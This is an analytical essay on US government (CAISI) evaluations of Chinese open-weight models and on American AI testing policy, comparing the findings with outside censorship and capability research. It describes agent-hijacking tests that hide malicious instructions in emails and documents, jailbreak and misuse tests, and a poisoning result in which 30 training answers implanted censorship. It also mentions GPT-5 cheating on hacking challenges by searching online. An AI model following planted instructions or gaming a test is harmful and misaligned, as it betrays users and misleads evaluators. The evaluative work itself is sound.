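A compliance rate does not measure how useful a model's help is. V3.1 solved far fewer hacking challenges than GPT-5, and a criminal might get more from a capable model that complies occasionally than from a weaker one that always complies. The release reports both results but does not connect them.

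### The test of party narratives

For the Action Plan's assignment on Communist Party talking points, CAISI used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. The models gave open-ended answers in English and Chinese, and CAISI counted the narratives that were "inaccurate and misleading". It gave American models the same test.

The plan had not required the test to cover only inaccurate narratives or to compare the results with American models. The test's designers chose to do both, which made it fairer and counts against the idea that officials wanted the worst possible score.

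It is less clear who wrote the questions. In its release, NIST credits the private benchmarks to CAISI and its partners but does not say who was responsible for this one. By July 2025, the State and Commerce Departments were already using a standard set of Chinese and English questions to check how closely Chinese models' answers matched Beijing's positions, according to a government memo described in Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). A State Department official said that the results might be published to raise awareness of the risks. CAISI's test may have grown out of the Commerce Department's part in that work, but no public evidence connects the two sets of questions. A connection would matter because the State Department competes with Beijing for influence, so its officials would have had a stake in the results of a test they had helped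 to write.

NIST also did not identify in its release who decided which narratives were inaccurate. This hardly matters for some claims, such as a denial that soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989, which is plainly false. It matters more when a model answers that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times, because "misleading" is a looser standard than "false" and the grader has to judge a disputed reading of history.

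Free-response answers need a human or an AI model to grade them, and CAISI did not specify in the release which it used. Grading errors have a large effect when the behavior being counted is rare. Suppose one model repeats false narratives in 10% of its answers and another in 1%, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers from both. The measured rates will be about 12% and 3%, so a tenfold difference will look like a fourfold one. Errors like these could have made DeepSeek look better by comparison, while a grader who was stricter with answers that sounded Chinese would have made it look worse.

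The release gives the factor of four without specifying a language. By Ticong's figures, V3.1 echoed misleading narratives about twice as often as the American models in English and four to six times as often in Chinese. If CAISI scored one answer to each of the 190 questions, V3.1's English rate of 5% is about ten answers, and the American models' 2 to 3% is four to six. The standard error of that difference is about 2 percentage points, so the English gap for this one model could be chance. In Chinese, V3.1 would have given about 23 such answers, and the gap is more than three times its standard error. Scoring several answers per question, or pooling results from all three DeepSeek models, would make the estimates more precise.

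A ratio also hides how common something is. Both 2% against 0.5% and 80% against 20% are "four times". At the lower rates, both models avoid the narratives at least 98% of the time, while at the higher rates one of them gives misleading answers most of the time. V3.1's rates are much nearer the low end, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. A reader who saw only "four times" under the heading "DeepSeek models advance Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives" could easily imagine the high end.

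The low rates do not show that DeepSeek's models are uncensored on China, because a model that refuses to discuss a subject censors it without repeating any false narrative. CAISI concluded that the filtering was "built directly into DeepSeek models", as quoted in MEXC's story. The method supports this conclusion because CAISI ran the weights itself, so DeepSeek could not filter the answers after the models produced them.

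### The press release and Lutnick's statement

The report's wording is fairly cautious. CAISI wrote that growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. According to Daily Security Review, the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. The release also says "may" but omits those limits. The security tests give some support to the warning about developers and consumers, since a hijacked agent can leak a customer's password. The warning about national security depends on a judgment about who will use these models and for what, which no benchmark measured.

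The release begins by claiming that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models in performance, cost, security and adoption". Different parts of that claim rest on different American models: GPT-5 for the lead in hacking, GPT-5-mini for the lower cost, and GPT-5 and Opus 4 for the resistance to hijacking. The wording could lead a reader to conclude that a single American model is better, cheaper and safer than anything from DeepSeek. GPT-5-mini might be, but the headline hijacking result does not cover it. The heading on cost has a similar fault, claiming that DeepSeek costs more than "comparable U.S. models" when the text below it mentions only one.

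"Adoption" is the weakest part of the sentence. The release's evidence is that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January 2025. The growth was from a low base, as R1 had only just come out in January, but it does not show a lag. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month. The claim of a lag holds on a broader count, because American companies still had the most downloads across all models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, according to MEXC's story.

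Lutnick went further than the agency. In the release, he said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This is fair for hacking but wrong for science and mathematics, if FDD's reading of the results is right. Lutnick was more exact on social media, where he wrote that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering", according to MEXC's story.

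He also said that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek was the only foreign company whose models CAISI had tested, so the results could not support a claim about foreign AI in general. Even for DeepSeek, the report described a possible risk, which "dangerous" presents as established, and "shortsighted" is an opinion about trade policy. A Commerce Secretary is entitled to such opinions, and readers can discount this one because the release attributes it to him, but they are less likely to discount NIST's own headings and opening sentence.

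Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, hoped the report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. The hijacking results alone could support such a ban. FDD argued from the same tests that American export controls must be too weak, because DeepSeek had improved so much under them. That argument depends on the results about DeepSeek's progress, which Lutnick's statement does not mention.

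### The published criticisms

The most detailed attack came from Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, who called the report a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* accused NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's online service, which sends users' prompts to China, and its downloadable weights, which anyone can run without sending data anywhere. This accusation mostly does not apply to the security tests, because CAISI ran the weights itself and measured behavior that does not depend on where the models run. An agent on a company's own server can still follow instructions in a malicious email and send passwords to a criminal. Hartford suggested that readers run the weights at home and watch their network traffic, but this would not reveal the problem, because an attack requires an agent with tools and a document containing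 the planted instruction.

The objection is stronger against the cost result. According to MEXC's story, which also criticized the report for not mentioning local installation, CAISI used the prices that companies charge for access to hosted models. Someone who runs V3.1 on their own machines pays for hardware and electricity instead, and the 35% figure doesn't cover those expenses. Hosting also affects speed and the amount of text a model can handle at once, and CAISI found DeepSeek worse on both. So the evaluation did mix hosted and local use, though not where Hartford saw the deception. Hartford also complained that NIST alleged a higher price per token without a method, but this misreads a finding about the total cost of tasks.

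Hartford also objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or France's Mistral, and suspected that open models in general have weaker safeguards. CAISI did include one American open model, gpt-oss. Hartford called it "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but in CAISI's test it resisted far better than DeepSeek's models. CAISI's headline comparison used only one common jailbreaking technique, however, and another might have given a different result. The gpt-oss result shows that an open model can resist that technique, but one model is too few to show that DeepSeek is unusually weak among open models. Including Llama and Mistral would have made the report more useful. Hartford also demanded a comparison with GPT-3 from 2020, which would have been of very little use to buyers in 2025.

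Hartford attributed the jailbreak result to DeepSeek's smaller spending on safety training. That may well be the cause, and it would count against any suspicion that DeepSeek had weakened its models on purpose, but the models would be just as easy to jailbreak whatever the cause.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the private benchmarks, and critics objected to this too, but CAISI had a good reason to use some. GPT-5's online searches during Cybench show how a public test can go wrong, and developers can also train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident. Outsiders can still check the public benchmarks, including those behind the hacking, software and hijacking results. The objection is strongest for the narrative test, where the scores depend on human judgment about politics and the administration had the clearest interest in the result. If CAISI had published even a sample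 of the questions with graded answers, readers could have judged its standard of "misleading" for themselves.

Hartford also complained that nobody tested the American models for American bias. CAISI did ask them its 190 questions about China, but those would not reveal whether a model trained mostly on American text repeats the US government's version of the Iraq War or of its trade disputes. That gap came from CAISI's assignment rather than from how the staff carried it out.

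Hartford stressed that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spying in DeepSeek's weights, and NIST did not claim to have found any. But the Action Plan had directed CAISI to consider the possibility of backdoors, and the release does not reveal whether the staff searched for them. A search that found nothing would have been useful and reassuring to anyone deciding whether to trust the weights.

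## Later reports on Chinese models and the tests of American models

CAISI published four more evaluations of Chinese models between December 2025 and July 2026. It explained its methods more fully than in the DeepSeek press release and reported more results that favored Chinese developers. It published no results on party narratives after the first evaluation. Over the same period CAISI tested many American models but published no report devoted to any of them. Confidentiality and security explain part of that difference. Politics may explain some of the rest. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its reviews, but within weeks it was publishing on Chinese models again.

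### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published a short web page about the model on December 12. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That description is fair for the hacking benchmark Cybench, where both models solved 40% of the challenges, but less fair for CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, where Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

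The table on the page also includes results that CAISI left out of its key findings. Kimi beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, 83.8% to 78.8%, and scored highest of the seven models on one mathematics contest. Its lead of 1.3 percentage points over GPT-5 on that contest means little, because it amounts to less than one problem on a 58-problem test.

CAISI repeated the test of party narratives with more questions and added Spanish and Arabic. It reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in the other two languages. Unlike the earlier "four times as many", these figures show how common the behavior is in each language. CAISI described the model as "highly censored" in Chinese, although the score measures agreement, not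 refusals to answer. Because the question set is larger, these percentages can't be compared with those in the first DeepSeek report.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on May 1, 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI got its estimate with a method borrowed from educational testing, called item response theory. Each model is treated like a student with an ability θ, and each task like an exam question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is then

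p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

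The margin of error on V4's score is 28 points, which is probably worth about a month. The choice and weighting of benchmarks matter more. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on all three mathematics contests and on one of two science benchmarks. It lost badly on three others:

- 46% to 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning
- 44% to 60% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language
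- 32% to 46% on a set of hacking challenges, where CAISI estimated V4's score from a sample

CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, so abstract reasoning, with one benchmark in the table, counted as much as mathematics, with three. An evaluator who gave more weight to mathematics and science would have found a much smaller lag.

There is a good case for CAISI's choice, though. The mathematics contests had become too easy to separate the leading models, all of which scored above 90%. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on them. CAISI also wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. That is the right safeguard against politically convenient selection, but outsiders can verify it only if CAISI publishes the list before running the tests.

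The cost comparison also improved. In the first report, the finding that DeepSeek was expensive depended on comparing it with one small American model. This time CAISI stated its rule for choosing models. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. CAISI put the overall result in a heading, "DeepSeek V4 Costs Less Than Other Models Of Similar Capability", which an official who wanted every report to make Chinese AI look like a bad purchase would not have approved.

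### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The most detailed of the later reports covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has July 8 on its cover but cites a stock-market value from July 17, so staff were still editing it after that date.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. It rated the model level with OpenAI's six-month-old GPT-5.2, and in hacking with the four-month-old Opus 4.6. These lags are shorter than V4's eight months, but CAISI had changed the tests in between. It had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had one of its worst results, and added a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench. These changes could account for some of the apparent Chinese progress.

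The staff made an effort to get good scores from the model. They used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests; without it, the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower. They also reproduced two of the company's published results to check their setup.

The security findings differ most from those of 2025. CAISI hid malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendar events and documents, and for each model picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that keeps inventing and refining new attacks until one works. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American models. Ten months earlier, CAISI's headline finding had been that a DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as American models to follow such instructions.

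The misuse results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without any stated malice. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counted against the model as much as a detailed correct one.

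In these safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models without any added filters. This setup favors the American models, but it matches how people would use each kind of model, and CAISI explained it in the appendix. CAISI also warned that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after the model and a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. It covers only hacking. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark in its own report, with a standard error of 0.9, and the joint page doesn't explain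 the difference. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it on 20 of 41 tasks on average.

The institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulated network had no active defenders.

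British participation gave some protection against political interference, because an American official who wanted to change a number would have needed the cooperation of a foreign government with its own copy of the results. Lutnick still used the assessment to declare American dominance in AI, as he had with the DeepSeek evaluation. He had better grounds this time, at least on hacking, because American models were well ahead in the tests.

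### How the series changed

| Report | Capabilities | Cost | Agent hijacking | Misuse safeguards | Party narratives | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | — | — | — | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | — | — |
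| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking only | — | — | In part | — | — |

Capabilities are the only subject covered in every report. The last three omit the test of party narratives, which the White House had specifically requested. CAISI gave no reason. It may have left the test out to save time, since NIST called this line of work "rapid-fire evaluation" in slides from March 2026, and free-text answers about politics take time to grade. CAISI may also have run the test on V4 or GLM-5.2 and withheld the scores, as the Action Plan's wording allows. But if officials had been dictating the contents of each report, they would most likely have kept this test.

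The tone changed at the same time. The first press release had "Shortcomings and Risks" in its title and included a statement from Lutnick. The later pages have neutral titles, include no statement from a politician, and often use "probably" and "appears". CAISI also put more of the results favorable to Chinese companies in its summaries, where busy readers would see them. These changes don't prove that the staff were free of pressure, but they make a standing order to disparage Chinese models unlikely.

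### What CAISI has published about American models

Most of CAISI's public results on American models come from these reports, because it needs American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, includes hacking scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for GPT-5.5. NIST's list of the center's publications through May 2026 includes no evaluation devoted to an American model since the center became CAISI. The last ones were the joint American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024.

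The list does include a 2025 post on work with leading American developers, which NIST presented as assigned by the Action Plan. The companies supplied much of the detail. OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and said it had fixed them. Anthropic described weaknesses that American and British testers had found in the filters around Claude. Neither account gave failure rates for several models side by side, as the DeepSeek report did.

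In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* lists tests before and after release, along with security research. The announcement included no test results.

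| What CAISI tested | Who published it | How much was public |
|---|---|---|
| American reference models, 2025–2026 | CAISI, in reports on Chinese models | Benchmark scores; some hijacking and jailbreak results |
| Cheating by GPT-5 on hacking challenges | CAISI, in a research post | Number of cases and how the model cheated |
| Security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's products | The companies, with a short CAISI post | Selected flaws and fixes; no comparison between companies |
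| Models covered by the May 2026 agreements | The Commerce Department | Names of the companies and purpose of the tests |

CAISI presents a high American hacking score as a lead over China, but the same score also measures danger. The Kimi K3 page warns that the model can attack a small network by itself, based on one success in ten attempts. Further down, it mentions that the best closed-weight models had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. The institutes gave no separate warning about those results. This was partly justified because they had tested the American models with filters off, and the public versions have them on.

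### Confidentiality and security as explanations

CAISI needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model, but not to test a Chinese open-weight one. According to NIST's slides, the agreements with developers provide early access to models, permission to jailbreak them despite the usual terms of service, and "confidential sharing of evaluation results". A company might stop cooperating if it expected the government to publicize its models' weaknesses in a press release.

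This is a strong reason to keep some results private, but not all of them. The safety institute published its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same kind of agreement. CAISI has also published scores that it probably needed the companies' help to get. For the GLM-5.2 report, it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external filters disabled, an option ordinary customers don't have. The companies can evidently accept the publication of some results, at least when they look good in them.

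Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, especially before the company has fixed the flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold a success rate. In one respect, the case for disclosing results is stronger for American models, because OpenAI can fix a hosted product for every customer before CAISI publishes, while Z.ai cannot fix copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

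CAISI's mission may also give it a reason to avoid embarrassing American companies, even if no official asks it to. Its focus areas in the March slides included supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI".

In June 2026, however, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. CAISI was to continue testing internally. On June 30, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to ask that they let the center publish. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)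 praises the center in particular for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones.

The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out the next month, so either the pause ended quickly or officials made exceptions for Chinese models. The pause cannot explain why CAISI published no report on an American model in the preceding year. But if the Journal's account is right, the pause is direct evidence that officials controlled publication, and the two later reports fit a policy of allowing reports on Chinese models.

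### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed the order on June 2 (Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026)). It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It also gave the central testing job to agencies other than CAISI. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They were also to set the threshold for which models would be covered and design the voluntary framework. Gizmodo, citing the Journal, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

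Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House completed the framework in early August and showed it to companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not to the public. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November.

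People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Excluding open models widens the gap in disclosure between American and Chinese models, whether or not anyone intends to protect American companies from criticism. The leading American models are mostly closed, so the government will test them with secret benchmarks under unpublished rules. The Chinese models that CAISI has reported on were open-weight or about to be, so CAISI can keep testing them in public.

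Secret benchmarks have the same advantage as CAISI's private ones, and attackers learn nothing from them. Keeping the rules secret is harder to defend. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the program. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted the need to classify some details but warned that people would suspect cronyism whenever a model was approved or blocked. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four agencies for information about how the reviews work and what their legal basis is, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

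### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. In practice, the models were unavailable to everyone until July 1. Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

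Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to licensing without a law, because companies have seen what can happen to one that displeases the government. He continued the argument in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in October. The Center for American Progress often criticizes Trump, but others share the concern. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, also called the system a "de facto licensing regime" in the Semafor story.

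No public evidence connects either decision to a CAISI finding. Conner's chronological account for the Center for American Progress cites no CAISI evaluation as grounds. He grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests instead that officials were less frightened by the model than angry at Anthropic, which had tried to limit the military's use of Claude.

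CAISI's published results are not enough to tell whether the Commerce Department had a technical reason to act. The closest results are for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and they were published after the ban. Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.5 at building exploits, 57.2% to 40.7%, but below it on the other set of hacking challenges, 65.6% to 70.5%. The first result might support special treatment for Anthropic's models, but the second would not. If CAISI tested Fable 5 or Mythos 5 before June 12, those results could show whether the department had a technical reason. If CAISI tested neither, the department took its most drastic step against an AI model without using its own testing center.

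## What outside researchers found about the same models

Anyone can download most of the Chinese models that CAISI tested, so outsiders can test them too. Their measurements give no sign that CAISI invented its results. Academic researchers also found heavy censorship in DeepSeek's models, and independent rankings also put Chinese models behind the best American ones in capability. Most disagreements are about degree, with some researchers finding more censorship than CAISI did and others finding a smaller capability gap. Outside work is much less useful for checking CAISI's results on jailbreaks and agent hijacking.

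### Censorship and party narratives

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They based the questions on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that Beijing had blocked. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

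The size of the difference between DeepSeek and American models depends on the measure. DeepSeek refused about 13 times as often as the most reluctant American model, but it gave completely inaccurate answers about two to four times as often as the American models. CAISI's finding of "four times as many" misleading narratives is close to the ratio for inaccuracy, probably because both tests are based on the content of answers. CAISI's count therefore didn't capture refusals, where DeepSeek differed most from the American models.

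Pan and Xu also asked about 30 less sensitive topics, where Chinese and American models differed much less, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply worse at answering questions. Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot prove that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. They list DeepSeek's model only as "DeepSeek", from 2025, so it may not be a version that CAISI tested. The Trump administration cannot have influenced the questions, which the study's supplement dates to June 2023.

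In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the original R1, which CAISI also tested. They first found that OpenAI's o3-mini declined about 83% of an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. Many of these prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting, so an evaluator could have mistaken the refusals for censorship of criticism of Beijing. The researchers therefore built a new set of about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored, excluding every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. R1 gave a stock answer favorable to China to 97% of the prompts in this set and openly refused the rest.

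The researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored, so the set can't be used to measure how often R1 censors in general. It is more useful for comparing languages and models. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. DeepSeek's V3, an older general-purpose model, censored only 13% of the English originals. The researchers also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, without first checking whether R1 would answer them. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics.

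The closest match to CAISI's results is a test by the nonprofit SpeechMap, which the China Media Project (2025) analyzed in June, three months before CAISI's first report. SpeechMap put 50 sensitive questions about China to several Chinese models and used another AI model to grade the answers. In Chinese, V3 answered 52% of the questions completely and R1 answered 30%. R1-0528, one of the versions CAISI tested, completely answered only one question (2%). It remained fairly open in English, though it still repeated Beijing's claim to Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India administers. CAISI reached the same conclusion about the model in its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking. It called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and its chart shows much more censorship in Chinese than in English.

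The outside studies disagree about the models' answers in English, however. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censored more than 90% of the new questions on 86 of their 96 topics. Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin mattered much more than the language of the question. DeepSeek may have relaxed its English answers in later versions, but that cannot fully explain the disagreement, since SpeechMap found the original R1 only slightly less open in English than R1-0528. The choice of topics probably matters too. Naseh and colleagues chose theirs with the help of an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, which favors the subjects Beijing is most sensitive about.

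### Hosted models, downloaded models and American scores

Chinese developers can censor a model during training or filter its answers on their own servers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, describes both methods. CAISI ran downloaded weights, so it could only have measured censorship from training. People who use DeepSeek's website may encounter more censorship than CAISI reported.

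Other researchers also found censorship in the weights themselves. Naseh and colleagues observed it in copies of R1 running outside DeepSeek's control. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares ten American, Chinese and other open-weight models on requests identical except for the country involved. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China, and the difference appeared even among open-weight models. They were especially unlikely to help organize people, even for a peaceful event supporting the government. In Chinese, they deflected requests more often than they refused them.

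Models trained on R1's output do not necessarily inherit its censorship. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training models from Alibaba and Meta on that output. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the prompts that R1 had censored, and each censored 0.3% or less. But adding only 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples produced a model that censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. A company that builds on a Chinese model would have to test its own version, because neither CAISI's score for R1 nor a good benchmark result is much evidence of whether that version censors answers.

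CAISI also found that American models repeated misleading party narratives 2 to 3% of the time, which outside work makes plausible. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* that examined how Chinese propaganda gets into the text companies use to train their models. There was no proof that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of such bias in every model it covers. Its method relied on software that distinguished sanitized text from other text with 91% accuracy, which makes it imprecise for measuring behavior as rare as CAISI found in American models.

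Noels, Bied and colleagues used the six official UN languages to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures (*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, 2025). They found some refusals or selective omissions in all the models, mostly suited to the home audience of each model's developer. CAISI's China-only test could not show this pattern in American models.

### Capability at the time of each report

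Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the scores for models in CAISI's first two reports, with 95% intervals where Epoch gives them.

| Model | Release | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | — |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |
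| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 144.2 | 141.5–146.4 |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.1 | 140.0–145.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 141.8 | 139.0–143.8 |
| gpt-oss (larger version) | August 2025 | 139.6 | 135.2–143.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 136.9–141.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 138.5 | 135.1–143.0 |

Epoch's scores support CAISI's finding that DeepSeek trailed the best American model by a wide margin. They also support the claim that GPT-5-mini was at least as capable as V3.1, which CAISI relied on in its cost comparison. Epoch puts R1-0528 above V3.1, while CAISI considered V3.1 the best of the three DeepSeek models. The intervals overlap, and the choice of tests could explain the rest of the disagreement, since V3.1's biggest lead over R1-0528 in CAISI's results was in software engineering.

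CAISI's results were more favorable to DeepSeek than Epoch's in one comparison. Epoch rates DeepSeek's V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss about equal, but V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks listed in CAISI's report on Kimi. If anyone had skewed the scores to favor American models, this comparison would probably look different.

CAISI's numbers for Kimi K2 Thinking seem sound, but its description of the model as "only a modest improvement" on V3.1 looks too harsh. On Epoch's index, Kimi closed more than half the gap between V3.1 and GPT-5. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025), published the day after the model's release, gave it 67 points on the Intelligence Index, well above every other open-weight model and behind only GPT-5 among closed ones. Part of the difference comes from CAISI's hacking tests, where Kimi's progress was uneven. But CAISI also called the improvement in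 mathematics modest, although Kimi gained about 7 percentage points on both of CAISI's mathematics contests.

The developer's figures also give some idea of whether CAISI's setup put Kimi at a disadvantage. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of about 500 software problems, Moonshot reported 71.3% for Kimi and 74.9% for GPT-5, while CAISI got 56.2% and 63.0%. CAISI's setup lowered Kimi's score by about 15 points and GPT-5's by about 12. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain the 3-point difference. CAISI's low scores for Chinese models on this benchmark mostly reflect a setup that lowered American scores too.

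### How many months behind?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This is close to CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind. By May 2026, Epoch was also reporting that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That comparison includes models from any country, and the best open model at the time was not necessarily DeepSeek's.

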